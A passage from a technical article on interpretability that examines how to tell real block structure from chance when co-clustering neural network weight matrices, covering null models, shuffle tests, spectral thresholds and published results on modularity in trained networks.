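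In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons have one main job. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* gives estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. With each neuron's positive and negative activations counted separately, about 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. An earlier project of his at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

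thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that those percentages do not measure a like-for-like improvement. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose. He also worries that neurons may act in combinations that their separate meanings do not reveal. The second objection matters for clustering because a group is a claim about how units act together, and clear individual meanings do not establish that claim.

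Even if Cammarata is right, the result supports grouping the rows of an MLP input matrix but does not weaken the objection to its column groups.

An analyst can avoid relying on stream coordinates by measuring the direct connections between the hidden units of two MLPs. If $W_2$ is the output matrix of an earlier MLP and $W$ is the input matrix of a later one, with the normalization gains folded in, the product $WW_2$ gives the strength of the direct path from each earlier hidden unit to each later one. Rotating the stream changes the factors to $WQ$ and $Q^{\top}W_2$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, but their product stays the same.

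In GPT-2 small this product has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, all corresponding to hidden units. Co-clustering its absolute values would pair groups of these units, and group membership would not depend on the stream's axes. The product omits the effects of attention and the MLPs in between. Its rank is also at most 768, so its entries are far from independent even in an untrained model.

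## Telling real blocks from chance ones

A clustering algorithm set to find k groups returns k groups whether or not the matrix has real blocks. Even in the random weights of an untrained layer, it finds groups that hold more of the weight than arbitrary groups would. To decide whether a trained layer has blocks, an analyst therefore has to compare the algorithm's score on that layer with its score on noise.

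### What arbitrary groups score

Suppose group g contains $m_g$ of the m output units and $n_g$ of the n input units. If we shuffle the row labels and the column labels independently, every entry of the matrix has the same chance of falling inside a paired group. The expected in-group share is therefore

$$\sum_g \frac{m_g}{m}\cdot\frac{n_g}{n}$$

for any matrix at all. This equals 1/k if the k groups are equal in size on at least one side, but it can be much higher otherwise. With two groups, one of which contains 90% of the output units and 90% of the inputs, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An in-group share of 0.8 would then be slightly worse than chance.

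Strong units raise the share in a similar way. If both groups are equal in size but the units of one group carry 90% of the total weight on each side, the share expected from the degrees alone is again 0.82, even when no unit connects preferentially to its own group. *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks* (2007) corrects for this with a null model, a rule for generating random graphs to compare against. The model keeps each unit's expected degree and allows edges only between the two sides. The bipartite modularity of a grouping is its in-group share minus the share expected under this model.

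### Why fitted groups score higher

Neither baseline accounts for the algorithm having chosen its groups to fit the matrix. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied this effect in graphs with randomly placed edges. In a graph of 200 nodes with a 2% chance of an edge between any two, one can typically find seven groups that contain nearly two thirds of the edges, about 36 in each group, although the graph has no structure. An arbitrary division into seven groups puts only about 8 edges inside each. Good divisions are rare, but there are so many possible divisions that some good ones almost always exist. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, survey later results of this kind for several families of random graph.

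For a weight matrix and two groups, a short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let $x_i$ be +1 or −1 according to the group of output unit i, and let $y_j$ do the same for input unit j. An entry is inside a group when $x_iy_j=1$, so the in-group share is

$$\frac12+\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}x_iy_j}{2\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}}$$

Now let the entries be independent, with mean μ and standard deviation s. If the groups are equal in size, the mean cancels in the numerator and only the noise remains. The strongest pattern in noise of standard deviation 1 has a singular value of about $\sqrt m+\sqrt n$, and the entries of its two vectors look like draws from a normal distribution. Replacing those entries by their signs keeps a factor of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ on each side, which gives

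$$\text{in-group share}\approx\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\cdot\frac{s}{\mu}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

For normally distributed weights with mean zero, s/μ is 0.76 for absolute values and 1.41 for squares. In a 64 by 64 matrix, this gives an estimate of about 0.56 for absolute weights and 0.61 for squared weights. The estimate for squared weights is probably a little high, because squaring creates a few very large entries, and singular vectors weighted towards those entries split the rest of the matrix less well. A reasonable round value is 0.60. These are leading-order estimates, and k-means or a different normalization would shift them slightly.

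A more thorough search would do better than the signs of one singular pair. Stojnic (2013), in *Asymmetric Little model and its ground state energies*, bounds the best possible two-way split of a normally distributed matrix from below. The bound is about 1.2 times the gain in the estimate above. According to Stojnic (2025), in *Ground state energies of multipartite p-spin models*, it agrees with a prediction from statistical physics, so the true optimum is probably close to it. If the bound carries over to absolute and squared weights, the shares in pure noise are:

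| Matrix and weights | Signs of the strongest singular pair | Best split, at least about |
|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64, absolute | 0.560 | 0.572 |
| 64 by 64, squared | 0.61 | 0.635 |
| 3,072 by 768, absolute | 0.513 | 0.516 |
| 3,072 by 768, squared | 0.524 | 0.529 |

The gain shrinks as the matrix grows, but ordinary statistical tests become more misleading. Suppose an analyst uses a t-test to compare the weights inside the groups with those outside, treating the groups as fixed in advance. In pure noise, the difference is about 10 standard errors for the 64 by 64 matrix and about 53 for a matrix the size of GPT-2 small's MLP input matrix. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, describe the same inflation of false positives when clusters are tested on the data used to form them. They derive a p-value that accounts for the clustering step. It applies to groups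 from k-means on the rows, so it would suit one-sided clustering better than joint grouping.

### When a real pattern stands out

Singular values offer a sharper test than the in-group share. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derived the threshold used earlier for groups that differ on only a few inputs. For noise of standard deviation s it is $s\,(mn)^{1/4}$. A weaker pattern leaves the largest singular value at the noise edge, $s(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)$. With s = 1, a pattern of strength θ above the threshold moves it to

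$$\frac{\sqrt{(m+\theta^2)(n+\theta^2)}}{\theta}$$

For a 3,072 by 768 matrix, the threshold is 39.2 and the noise edge is 83.1. A pattern less than half as strong as the strongest pattern in the noise can therefore stand out, because the pattern and the noise add together.

We can turn the threshold into an in-group share. If two equal blocks hold a share f of the absolute weight, the entries inside average μ(2f) and those outside μ(2 − 2f). This is a pattern of strength $(2f-1)\mu\sqrt{mn}$. Setting it equal to the threshold gives

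$$f=\frac12+\frac{s}{2\mu\,(mn)^{1/4}}$$

or about 0.51 for the 3,072 by 768 matrix. Two blocks that hold 51% of the absolute weight are therefore already detectable in principle. For twelve equal blocks the figure is about 10.1%, where chance gives 8.3%. In a 64 by 64 matrix, two blocks need about 55%.

Blocks can be detectable even when they are barely separated. Suppose the block structure is slightly stronger, with the two blocks holding 52% of the weight. The largest singular value is then about 104, far above the noise edge, and the signs of the singular vectors place about 91% of the hidden units and 99% of the inputs correctly. But 48% of every unit's weight still crosses between the groups, so neither block can be studied on its own. The normalized cut is 0.96, compared with 1 for a completely even matrix.

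A matrix can also have blocks without having an outlier singular value. *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) shows that when a matrix has many blocks or a very sparse pattern, reliable detection can be possible in principle even though the singular values contain no sign of the structure.

### Shuffle tests on trained networks

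Real weights are neither exactly normal nor equally variable, so formulas for ideal noise may mislead. A shuffle test builds the comparison from the trained weights themselves. Filan and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Cluster the trained network into 12 groups and compute the normalized cut.
2. Randomly permute the entries within each weight matrix, cluster the result with the same algorithm, and compute its normalized cut.
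3. Repeat the second step to obtain 50 shuffled copies.
4. Compute a p-value from the trained network's rank among the copies, and a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between its score and their mean.

The test allows for the selection effect because the algorithm also picks the best groups it can find in every copy. If the trained network beats all 50 copies, the p-value is 1/51, or just under 0.02, which is the lowest value 50 copies can give, however strong the structure. For this reason, *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), a study of an insect's neural wiring, used 1,000 randomized copies.

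In the main experiments, Filan and colleagues trained the digit classifiers described earlier on the MNIST images and then pruned them until 90% of the weights were zero. For each method of training there were five networks, with these average normalized cuts:

| Training method | Trained | Shuffled | Networks that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
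| Dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Penalty on squared weights (L2) | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Penalty on absolute weights (L1) | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

The result was clearest for networks trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. These networks had normalized cuts about 23 standard deviations below those of their shuffled versions. The groups are still weakly separated in absolute terms. Dividing the normalized cut by 12 gives the average share of weight that leaves a group, which is 70% in the trained networks and 77% in the shuffled ones. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

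Larger networks also differ from their shuffled copies by an amount that is statistically significant but small. For ResNet-34, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the normalized cut was 6.318, while the shuffled copies averaged 6.375 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The network beat all 100 copies, and its score was many standard deviations below their average, but less than 1% lower. Smaller convolutional networks that were trained on MNIST and pruned did not beat their copies, with or without dropout.

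The L1 result is the opposite, since shuffling made those networks much easier to divide. This is probably because the L1 penalty leaves a few large weights among many that are close to zero. For example, if four large weights in a 4 by 4 matrix all lie in one row, they connect four inputs to one output, and no division can separate these units without cutting a large weight. If a shuffle scatters the weights over different rows and columns, they form four nearly isolated pairs. A low normalized cut in an L1-trained network therefore need not come from blocks formed during training. Before pruning, the L1 networks had an average score of 9.06, lower than the 9.97 of the dropout networks, but their shuffled versions averaged 6.50.

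Filan and colleagues also tried other numbers of groups, with ten networks per condition and 320 shuffles of each network. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, at least seven of the ten networks in every condition had a lower normalized cut than all their shuffled copies, but with two groups, none did. This may be because the best two-way division separates early layers from late ones. Shuffling within layers leaves such a division intact, so the trained network has no advantage. In a network with five weight matrices of equal total weight, cutting through the middle matrix gives a normalized cut of 0.4, not far from the measured values of 0.31 to 0.33. If this explanation is right, the two-group result is little evidence about blocks inside a single matrix, which can't be divided by depth.

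Two controls tie the structure to learning. When the networks trained on too many randomly labeled random images to learn, none of the 20 pruned networks beat its shuffled copies. When they memorized 3,000 such images, all ten networks trained without dropout beat their shuffled copies, averaging 8.75 compared with 9.15. Gradient descent and pruning alone were therefore not enough to produce the structure, but it did not require a meaningful task.

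Filan and colleagues also planted weak groups before training. They gave each hidden unit one of ten tags, strengthened the initial weights between units with the same tag and weakened the others. After training and pruning on MNIST, the normalized cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffles, and accuracy did not fall. The test therefore responds strongly to planted groups, far more than it does to ordinary networks.

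### What each kind of shuffle rules out

Permuting all entries of a weight matrix keeps their values but scrambles their positions. If a trained matrix scores better than such shuffled copies, the distribution of its weights cannot be the whole explanation, but many other causes remain. In a pruned network, the pattern of zeros may already form groups. Filan and colleagues therefore also permuted only the nonzero entries, leaving the zeros in place. The representative networks they tested still scored better than these copies, so the placement of the remaining weights matters too. These copies scored better than fully shuffled ones, especially for networks trained with dropout, so pruning had removed weights in a pattern that favours groups.

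A network can also beat both kinds of copy because some units are much stronger than others. To rule this out, the copies must keep each unit's degree, which is its number of neighbours. In a sparse graph, the usual method picks two edges and swaps their ends. For example, if output 1 is connected to input 1 and output 2 to input 2, the swap connects output 1 to input 2 and output 2 to input 1. All four units keep the same degree, but if the edges have weights, a unit's total weight can change. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* keeps each weight with its sending neuron, so the swaps preserve every neuron's total outgoing weight but not its total incoming weight.

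A dense layer has no missing edges, so it can't be randomized by swapping edges. One alternative is to permute the entries, then rescale rows and columns in turn until every unit has its original degree. This preserves the degrees exactly but the set of weights only approximately. Another is to split each weight into many small edges of equal size and reconnect them at random. *Scale invariance and statistical significance in complex weighted networks* (Silva, Kojaku and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting p-values depend on the unit of measurement chosen for the weights. Making the small edges a hundred times smaller makes the distribution of scores in the randomized layers about ten times narrower, so almost any difference becomes significant if the edges are small enough.

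Silva and colleagues recommend placing the edges first and then drawing each weight from an exponential distribution whose mean depends on the two units. This removes the dependence on scale. It would be somewhat too strict for a dense layer, because exponential weights vary more than the absolute values of normal weights. Their standard deviation equals their mean, rather than 0.76 times the mean.

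The main options compare as follows:

| Shuffle | What the copies keep | What a better score than the copies rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | The set of weights | The weight distribution as the only cause |
| Nonzero entries only | The weights and the positions of the zeros | The pruning pattern as the only cause |
| Degree-preserving | Each unit's total weight | Strong and weak units as the only cause |

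*Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026), which compares brain wiring with rewired copies, warns that a single comparison can confuse the effect of the wiring with the effect of how weights are placed on it. It recommends assigning weights to the real wiring by the same random rule used for the copies, and averaging over at least 25 draws. For a pruned layer, this would isolate the contribution of the zeros. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) describes the choice of null model as one of the most important decisions in its work. Its strictest test requires the real score to exceed the 95th percentile of scores under each null model.

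Permuting the entries of the product $WW_2$ of two MLPs' matrices would destroy its low rank, so a fair random comparison shuffles each matrix separately and then multiplies them.

None of these shuffles distinguishes blocks from smooth patterns. Suppose the units on each side differ gradually, with the entries of a singular vector spread evenly between a negative and a positive extreme. This pattern can have the same singular value as two true blocks. If we split it at zero, the in-group share exceeds one half by three quarters as much as it would for the blocks. Both matrices would score well above their shuffled versions, so an analyst should also plot the coordinates and check whether they form separate clumps.

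### Choosing the number of groups

Researchers cannot choose k from the normalized cut alone, because for an even matrix it equals k − 1, so it rises with every added group. They usually look for a gap in the singular values instead. In the earlier example of four equal blocks, all singular values after the fourth are zero, so the gap correctly gives k = 4. With noise, the later values fill the range up to the noise edge, and only values above that edge can count towards k.

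Parallel analysis estimates the edge from the data. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes the standard procedure, which permutes the entries of each column separately, by default 19 times. It accepts the first pattern if its singular value exceeds the largest singular value of every permuted copy, then compares the second pattern with the second-largest values, and so on until a pattern fails. A strong pattern can hide weaker ones, because permuting the entries turns it into extra noise. If one pattern accounts for three quarters of the variance in a 3,072 by 768 matrix, the entries of the permuted copies have twice the standard deviation of the actual noise. The estimated edge then rises from 83 to 166, and the test misses the blocks with a singular value of 104. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) also describes existing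 versions as sensitive to large signals. One remedy is to subtract each accepted pattern before testing the next.

*Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) randomly flips the signs of entries instead of permuting them, so each entry keeps its magnitude and position. This suits signed weights, but the flips have no effect if the analyst then takes absolute values.

For checkerboard structure, the numbers of row groups and column groups must be chosen separately. In *Goodness-of-fit Test for Latent Block Models*, Watanabe and Suzuki (2019) subtract each block's average, divide by its standard deviation and test whether the largest singular value of the result is too large to be noise. They start with one row group and one column group, then try (1, 2) and (2, 1), then the pairs that add up to four, and so on until a pair fits. Finding three row groups and two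 column groups takes at most ten tests. A layer of GPT-2 small's size would fail the test at the 5% level if its largest remaining singular value were 83.3 instead of 83.1, so even a small departure from perfect blocks can lead the method to choose more groups. The test also assumes that entries within each block are independent and that no block is very small.

The singular values of trained transformer weight matrices rarely show a clear gap. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) finds that query matrices develop many singular values outside the range expected of a random matrix, while those of attention-output matrices stay closer to that range. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026), Dewage, Pensky and colleagues count an average of 275 outliers among the 768 singular values of each query matrix in BERT-base, an older language model, which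 is too many to use as the number of groups.

The count is also doubtful. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the longer side to the shorter. With the usual formula for the noise edge, this estimate puts about 31% of the singular values of a random square matrix above the edge, or about 240 of 768. The large singular values do matter, since removing all outliers from the attention matrices of Mistral-7B reduced its accuracy on three benchmarks to near chance. But a pattern can affect accuracy without dividing the units into groups.

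Running the shuffle test at several values of k and reporting every result is therefore safer than using the spectrum to choose a single k.

### Stability across starts, entries and training runs

To make k-means depend less on its starting centres, Filan and colleagues used 10 starts for small networks and 100 for the ImageNet models, where they found clustering less stable. An analyst can measure how well two runs agree with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

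Agreement between k-means starts does not show that groups are real. With two groups and one singular pair, k-means only has to choose a cutting point on a line, so it finds nearly the same division each time, even in pure noise. A better check is to hide a random half of the entries, fill the gaps with the values expected from the degrees, and cluster the result. The hidden entries played no part in choosing the groups, so their in-group share has no selection effect, and in noise it falls to the level expected from the degrees. Hiding entries makes the check somewhat less sensitive. For a 3,072 by 768 matrix, the smallest detectable share for two equal blocks rises from about 51.0% to 51.4%.

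Retraining the same architecture from a different random seed tests whether training reliably produces the structure, and the results can vary widely. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, ten networks trained without dropout on small photographs (CIFAR-10) differed only in their seeds. One had a lower normalized cut than all 320 of its shuffles, while five had a higher normalized cut than all of their shuffles.

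*Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) found that networks trained from different seeds grouped images about equally well, but the groups contained largely different images, so similar scores do not imply similar groups. The same could happen with groups of units, and it is harder to check because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. In the first layer of an image classifier, the input units are the same pixels in every run, so an analyst can compare the input groups directly. To compare groups of hidden units, the analyst first has to match the units of the two networks, for example by the correlation of their activations on the same data.

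## What co-clustering has found in trained networks

The shuffle tests by Filan and colleagues treated each network as one large graph, while other researchers have looked for blocks in single layers. In ordinary trained layers, the groups they found hold only slightly more of the weight than expected by chance. Clear blocks appear when something in the training favours them.

### A task with four independent parts

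A failure to find blocks is weak evidence that there are none unless the method can find blocks where they exist. For a suitable test case, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Each output was a different random nonlinear function of one input, so the task had four independent parts. A network can compute the outputs in four separate channels, or it can mix the inputs in its early layers and unmix them later.

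During training, random noise was added to each hidden unit's activity h, with a variance proportional to $|h|^{\alpha}$. With α = 0, the noise is equally strong for every unit. With α = 1, its variance grows in proportion to activity, as in the firing of many biological neurons. With α = 2, its standard deviation grows in proportion to activity.

Qian and colleagues then clustered only the output units of each weight matrix. They took absolute weights, scaled each row to length one, and built a graph of the output units with the cosine similarity between rows as edge weights. If there are four separate channels, the graph's Laplacian should have four eigenvalues near 0, one per disconnected group, followed by a jump towards 1. The trained networks showed this pattern for α = 1 and α = 2, and sorting the units by group revealed clear blocks. There were no clear blocks for α = 0, or in a linear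 network trained with α = 2.

Joint grouping would find the same channels, because it also recovers fully separate blocks. The experiment therefore confirms that spectral clustering detects such blocks, but it doesn't show any advantage of joint grouping over clustering one side.

It also shows that a network may have no blocks even when its task splits perfectly. For a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an expected error of

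$$s^2\sum_{i,j}(W_2)_{ij}^2\,|h_j|^{\alpha}$$

where s sets the strength of the noise, $h_j$ is the activity of hidden unit j and $(W_2)_{ij}$ is its weight to output i. When α = 0 the activity drops out, which leaves the usual penalty on squared weights. Rotating the hidden units does not change that sum, so mixing the channels costs nothing. When α is positive, the penalty also depends on activity, and training favours hidden units that respond to one input and stay quiet otherwise. The blocks had a price, since stronger noise separated the channels more clearly but raised the test error.

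### The BSGC algorithm and its scores

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, applied co-clustering to single layers of ordinary networks. Their algorithm, Bipartite Spectral Graph Clustering (BSGC), has three steps:

1. Normalize an m by n similarity matrix by its row and column sums, as in Dhillon's method.
2. Compute the first k pairs of singular vectors.
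3. Run k-means with k groups on the left vectors, and separately on the right vectors.

Unlike Dhillon's method, BSGC keeps the first singular pair, which reflects only the units' degrees, and does not divide the coordinates by the square roots of the degrees. Differences in the units' overall strength can therefore influence the groups.

In the weight-based version, the similarity matrix is the layer's weight matrix. The gradient-based version assumes that weights that change together during training probably belong to the same circuit. Each entry of its similarity matrix is "the average cosine similarity of the gradients of each parameter", but the description doesn't specify which gradients are compared or how negative entries are handled. The algorithm's first step fails if a row or column sum is negative, so the calculation must have included a conversion that the printed algorithm leaves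 out.

In 2025, Golechha and colleagues used the same algorithm in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, a revised and much extended study. Both papers score a grouping by the share of weight that lies between row groups and column groups with the same number, but the 2024 formula sums signed weights and the 2025 formula sums squared weights. The signed version is not a true share, because negative weights can push the score above 1. In the matrix with rows (3, −1) and (−1, 3), the weights inside the two groups sum to 6 and all the weights sum to 4, so the score is 1.5.

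For a small convolutional network trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs, both papers report a score of about 0.6 with two groups. The two formulas would normally give different values, so it is unclear which one produced the published score. The gradient-based groups scored somewhat higher than the weight-based ones, but still not far above 1/k, the score of random equal groups. The 2025 paper also gives scores for Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters:

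| Number of groups k | 1/k | Before training for blocks | After two epochs of training for blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

Golechha and colleagues conclude from the low scores before this training that the groups in ordinary networks are "highly enmeshed", meaning strongly connected to one another.

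### Why a low score need not mean weak blocks

The printed algorithm runs k-means separately on the rows and the columns and never matches the labels, which alone would push the score towards 1/k. A given row group and column group share a number in exactly 1/k of all possible numberings of the column groups, so the score averaged over those numberings is 1/k for every matrix, with or without blocks. Four perfect blocks of equal size would score 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many numbers match, and only one of the 24 numberings gives 1.

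The best numbering cannot score below this average, so correctly matched groups always score at least 1/k. The published Pythia scores for four, six and eight groups are below 1/k, so at least some of those groups were not matched in the best way. The code may skip the matching, as the printed algorithm does, or the scores may belong to the arbitrary groups used in the 2025 paper to train for blocks. In either case, the scores do not measure the best blocks in Pythia. According to both papers, the code will be released later, and it may differ from the printed steps.

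If the cause is unmatched labels, the scores still suggest that the blocks are weak. With perfect blocks and random numbering, a single matrix's score has a standard deviation of 1/k, or 0.25 for four groups. Averaging over the 12 MLP matrices of Pythia-70M would reduce this to about 0.07. The four scores for k = 4 and above all lie within 0.011 of 1/k. If the scores come from arbitrary groups, they don't measure how strong the blocks are.

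The scores for two groups are easier to interpret. Swapping the two column labels turns a score s into 1 − s, so for a single matrix a score of 0.6 already reflects the better pairing. A score of 0.6 in the CIFAR-10 network is little evidence of blocks, because the network contains 64 by 64 layers, and the best groups in pure noise of that size hold about 0.60 of the squared weight.

Pythia's MLP matrices are larger, 2,048 by 512, and the same estimate for noise gives only 0.53, so its score of 0.601 might reflect real structure. However, k-means groups can differ in size, and if the larger group held 72% of the units on each side, arbitrary groups would also score 0.60. A shuffle test could tell these cases apart, but the papers compare their scores only with 1/k.

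For two groups, then, "highly enmeshed" is a fair description of what BSGC found. For more groups, the printed evidence does not establish it.

### Rearranging convolutions into blocks

Research on compressing image networks provides a second measurement, using a method that pairs each group of input channels with one group of output channels. In a group convolution, the input and output channels are each divided into G groups, and each output group takes input from only one input group, so the layer has 1/G of the usual weights. Converting a trained layer to this form requires choosing which channels to group together, which means finding equal-sized blocks in a matrix with one entry per kernel.

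In *Efficient Structured Pruning and Architecture Searching for Group Convolution*, Zhao and Luk (2018) measured a kernel's size as the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Their method fills one block at a time. It sorts the input channels by the total size of their kernels in the block, does the same for the output channels, and repeats both steps ten times. It then fixes the chosen channels before moving to the next block.

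On artificial matrices with hidden blocks, the method usually recovered all of the block weight. On ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, it kept only about 3% more weight than dividing the channels in their existing order. If the 3% means percentage points, the gain is close to what chance would produce. Choosing the best two groups in a 256 by 256 layer of pure noise gains about 3 points when each kernel is a single weight. The layers of ResNet-50 have between 64 and 2,048 channels.

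Even so, sorting improved accuracy. The figures are error rates in percent after removing all weight outside the blocks and training further:

| Network and images | Groups | Channels sorted | Existing order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2 | 25.90 | 28.04 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 6.69 | 7.13 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 9.39 | 11.17 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 27.63 | 28.08 |
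| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 8 | 33.28 | 37.29 |

The original ResNet-50 had an error of 23.85%. Dividing its layers into two groups raised the error by about two percentage points with sorting and four without. Dividing the layers of the smaller ResNet-18 into eight groups raised its error much more, from 30.24% to 44.71%, and left it with 16% of its parameters.

Sorting can help even when the groups it finds are not real, because it mixes channels between groups. If every layer keeps its channels in the existing order instead, the groups of successive layers line up and exchange no information. An experiment by Zhao and Luk helps separate the effect of mixing from the effect of real groups. They trained ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100 from scratch with arbitrary groups, with and without a fixed shuffle of the channels between layers. With two groups, the error was 26.63% without the shuffle and 23.77%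 with it, compared with 23.66% for the network whose groups came from trained weights. With four groups, the corresponding errors were 32.00%, 26.60% and 27.15%. Arbitrary groups therefore did about as well as chosen ones when information could pass between them.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Structured Sparsification with Joint Optimization of Group Convolution and Channel Shuffle*, state that no reordering can turn a normally trained convolution into exact blocks unless training has made it sparse, since every weight outside the blocks must be zero. Their method finds the best order of the output channels with the input order fixed, then the best order of the input channels, and repeats. Each step is a linear program, which can be solved exactly and efficiently. As training continues, a penalty shrinks the weights outside the current blocks, so the final blocks depend as much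 on the penalty as on the original weights.

### Transformer layers compared with shuffled copies

A shuffle test on single transformer layers gives clearer evidence of weak structure. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, studied DeiT-III, an image classifier with 12 transformer blocks. For each block, Zhang built a graph from the MLP's 768 input coordinates, 3,072 hidden units and 768 output coordinates, with absolute weights as edges. Every edge has a hidden unit at one end, so the graph is bipartite, and clustering it amounts to co-clustering the 3,072 by 1,536 matrix

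$$\begin{pmatrix}|W| & |W_2|^{\top}\end{pmatrix}$$

A residual-stream coordinate appears in this matrix once as an input and once as an output, and may belong to a different group each time.

Zhang divided each graph into 12 groups and compared its normalized cut with the average for 20 copies whose weights had been shuffled within each matrix. The test covered the original network and versions pruned with Wanda, a method that scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input and removes the lowest-scoring weights of every output unit. After pruning, the networks trained for two more epochs. The gaps are averages over the 12 transformer blocks:

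| Network | Cut below shuffled copies by | Cut below copies that keep the zeros in place by | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | – | 83.7% |
| Trained further, no pruning | 0.27 | – | 81.6% |
| 70% of weights removed | 0.54 | 0.33 | 80.4% |
| 90% of weights removed | 1.03 | 0.48 | 61.5% |

The scores of the shuffled copies had a standard deviation of only about 0.002, so the structure in the original network is real, but it is slight. In the original network, the share of weight that leaves a group is on average 2.3 percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies. The average difference grows to 4.5 points after removing 70% of the weights and 8.6 points after removing 90%.

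Zhang reports these gaps but not the cuts, which we can estimate. If the weight were spread evenly, 12 equal groups would have a cut of 11. For normally distributed weights in a matrix of this shape, the singular values of pure noise set a lower limit of about 10.6 on the cut. The original MLPs should therefore have cuts between roughly 10.4 and 10.7, so 87 to 89% of the average group's weight connects it to other groups. A similar estimate for the network with 90% of its weights removed gives a cut between 8.5 and 10, or 71 to 83% of the average group's weight.

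The structure was strongest near the input. In the original network the gap was 0.45 in each of the first three transformer blocks and between 0.10 and 0.19 in the last four.

Most of the increase with moderate pruning came from the positions of the zeros. Between 10% and 70% pruning, the gap to fully shuffled copies doubled from 0.27 to 0.54, while the gap to copies that kept the zeros in place stayed at 0.33. Very small groups may also exaggerate the change, because the normalized cut counts each of them as much as a group with a thousand units. Groups with less than 1% of a graph's nodes made up 20% of all groups in the original network and about 40% in the pruned ones, although together they never held more than 1.5% of the nodes.

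### What the groups do

Zhang also tested whether the networks with more separated weights made decisions in a simpler way. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang searched for a circuit, the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the network's decision between that class and all others. The network has 74,160 nodes, each of which is a single hidden unit, stream coordinate or part of an attention head. To make the circuits comparable, Zhang matched them on how closely they agreed with the full network.

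The average circuit used 15.0% of the nodes in the original network and 15.8% in the networks with 70% and 90% of their weights removed. Only about a third of the classes had a smaller circuit after pruning. The circuits contained fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

A repair experiment supports the circuits' relevance. After pruning 70% of the weights without further training, restoring the pruned weights in a class's circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, whereas restoring the same number elsewhere undid at most 42%. The comparison of circuit sizes is less certain. When Zhang let the network's normalization layers amplify the signals that remained after removing nodes, the pruned networks' circuits looked smaller, but the uncertainty was too large to confirm a difference.

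The circuits in this experiment were not the spectral groups, so it leaves open whether an individual group has a function. Hod and colleagues tested groups directly in image classifiers. In their layer-wise method, the graph contains one layer and the layers just before and after it, which gives the same kind of matrix as Zhang's. They compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, in two ways. They removed the group and measured the loss of accuracy, and they generated an image that excited the whole group as strongly as possible and measured the total activation. Converted from the paper's effect measure, the differences from random groups were roughly as follows:

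| Network and images | Accuracy lost on removal | Strongest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 13% more | 5% higher |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 31% less | 1% higher |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 32% less | 3% higher |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 40% more | 16% higher |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | 22% higher |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 6% less | – |

A typical group was more important than a random one in only two of the five networks tested. Hod and colleagues put more weight on a different statistic, which showed that more groups than expected ranked among the most important. They consider this useful for choosing which groups to study further.

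The activation results are more consistent but have another possible explanation. The random groups match the real ones in size and layer, but not in how large their units' weights are. A group of units with large weights will respond strongly to a suitable image even if the units detect unrelated features.

The groups did not specialize in particular classes. In every network, removing a spectral group spread the damage more evenly across classes than removing a random group did. Hod and colleagues found no clear difference between layer-wise and network-wide groups, or between groups based on weights and groups based on correlated activity. One exception is the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, where layer-wise groups based on activity reached about 120% more activation than random groups, while those based on weights reached 3% more. None of the four methods clustered a layer's units by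 their incoming weights alone, so the study cannot show whether grouping the inputs at the same time made a difference.

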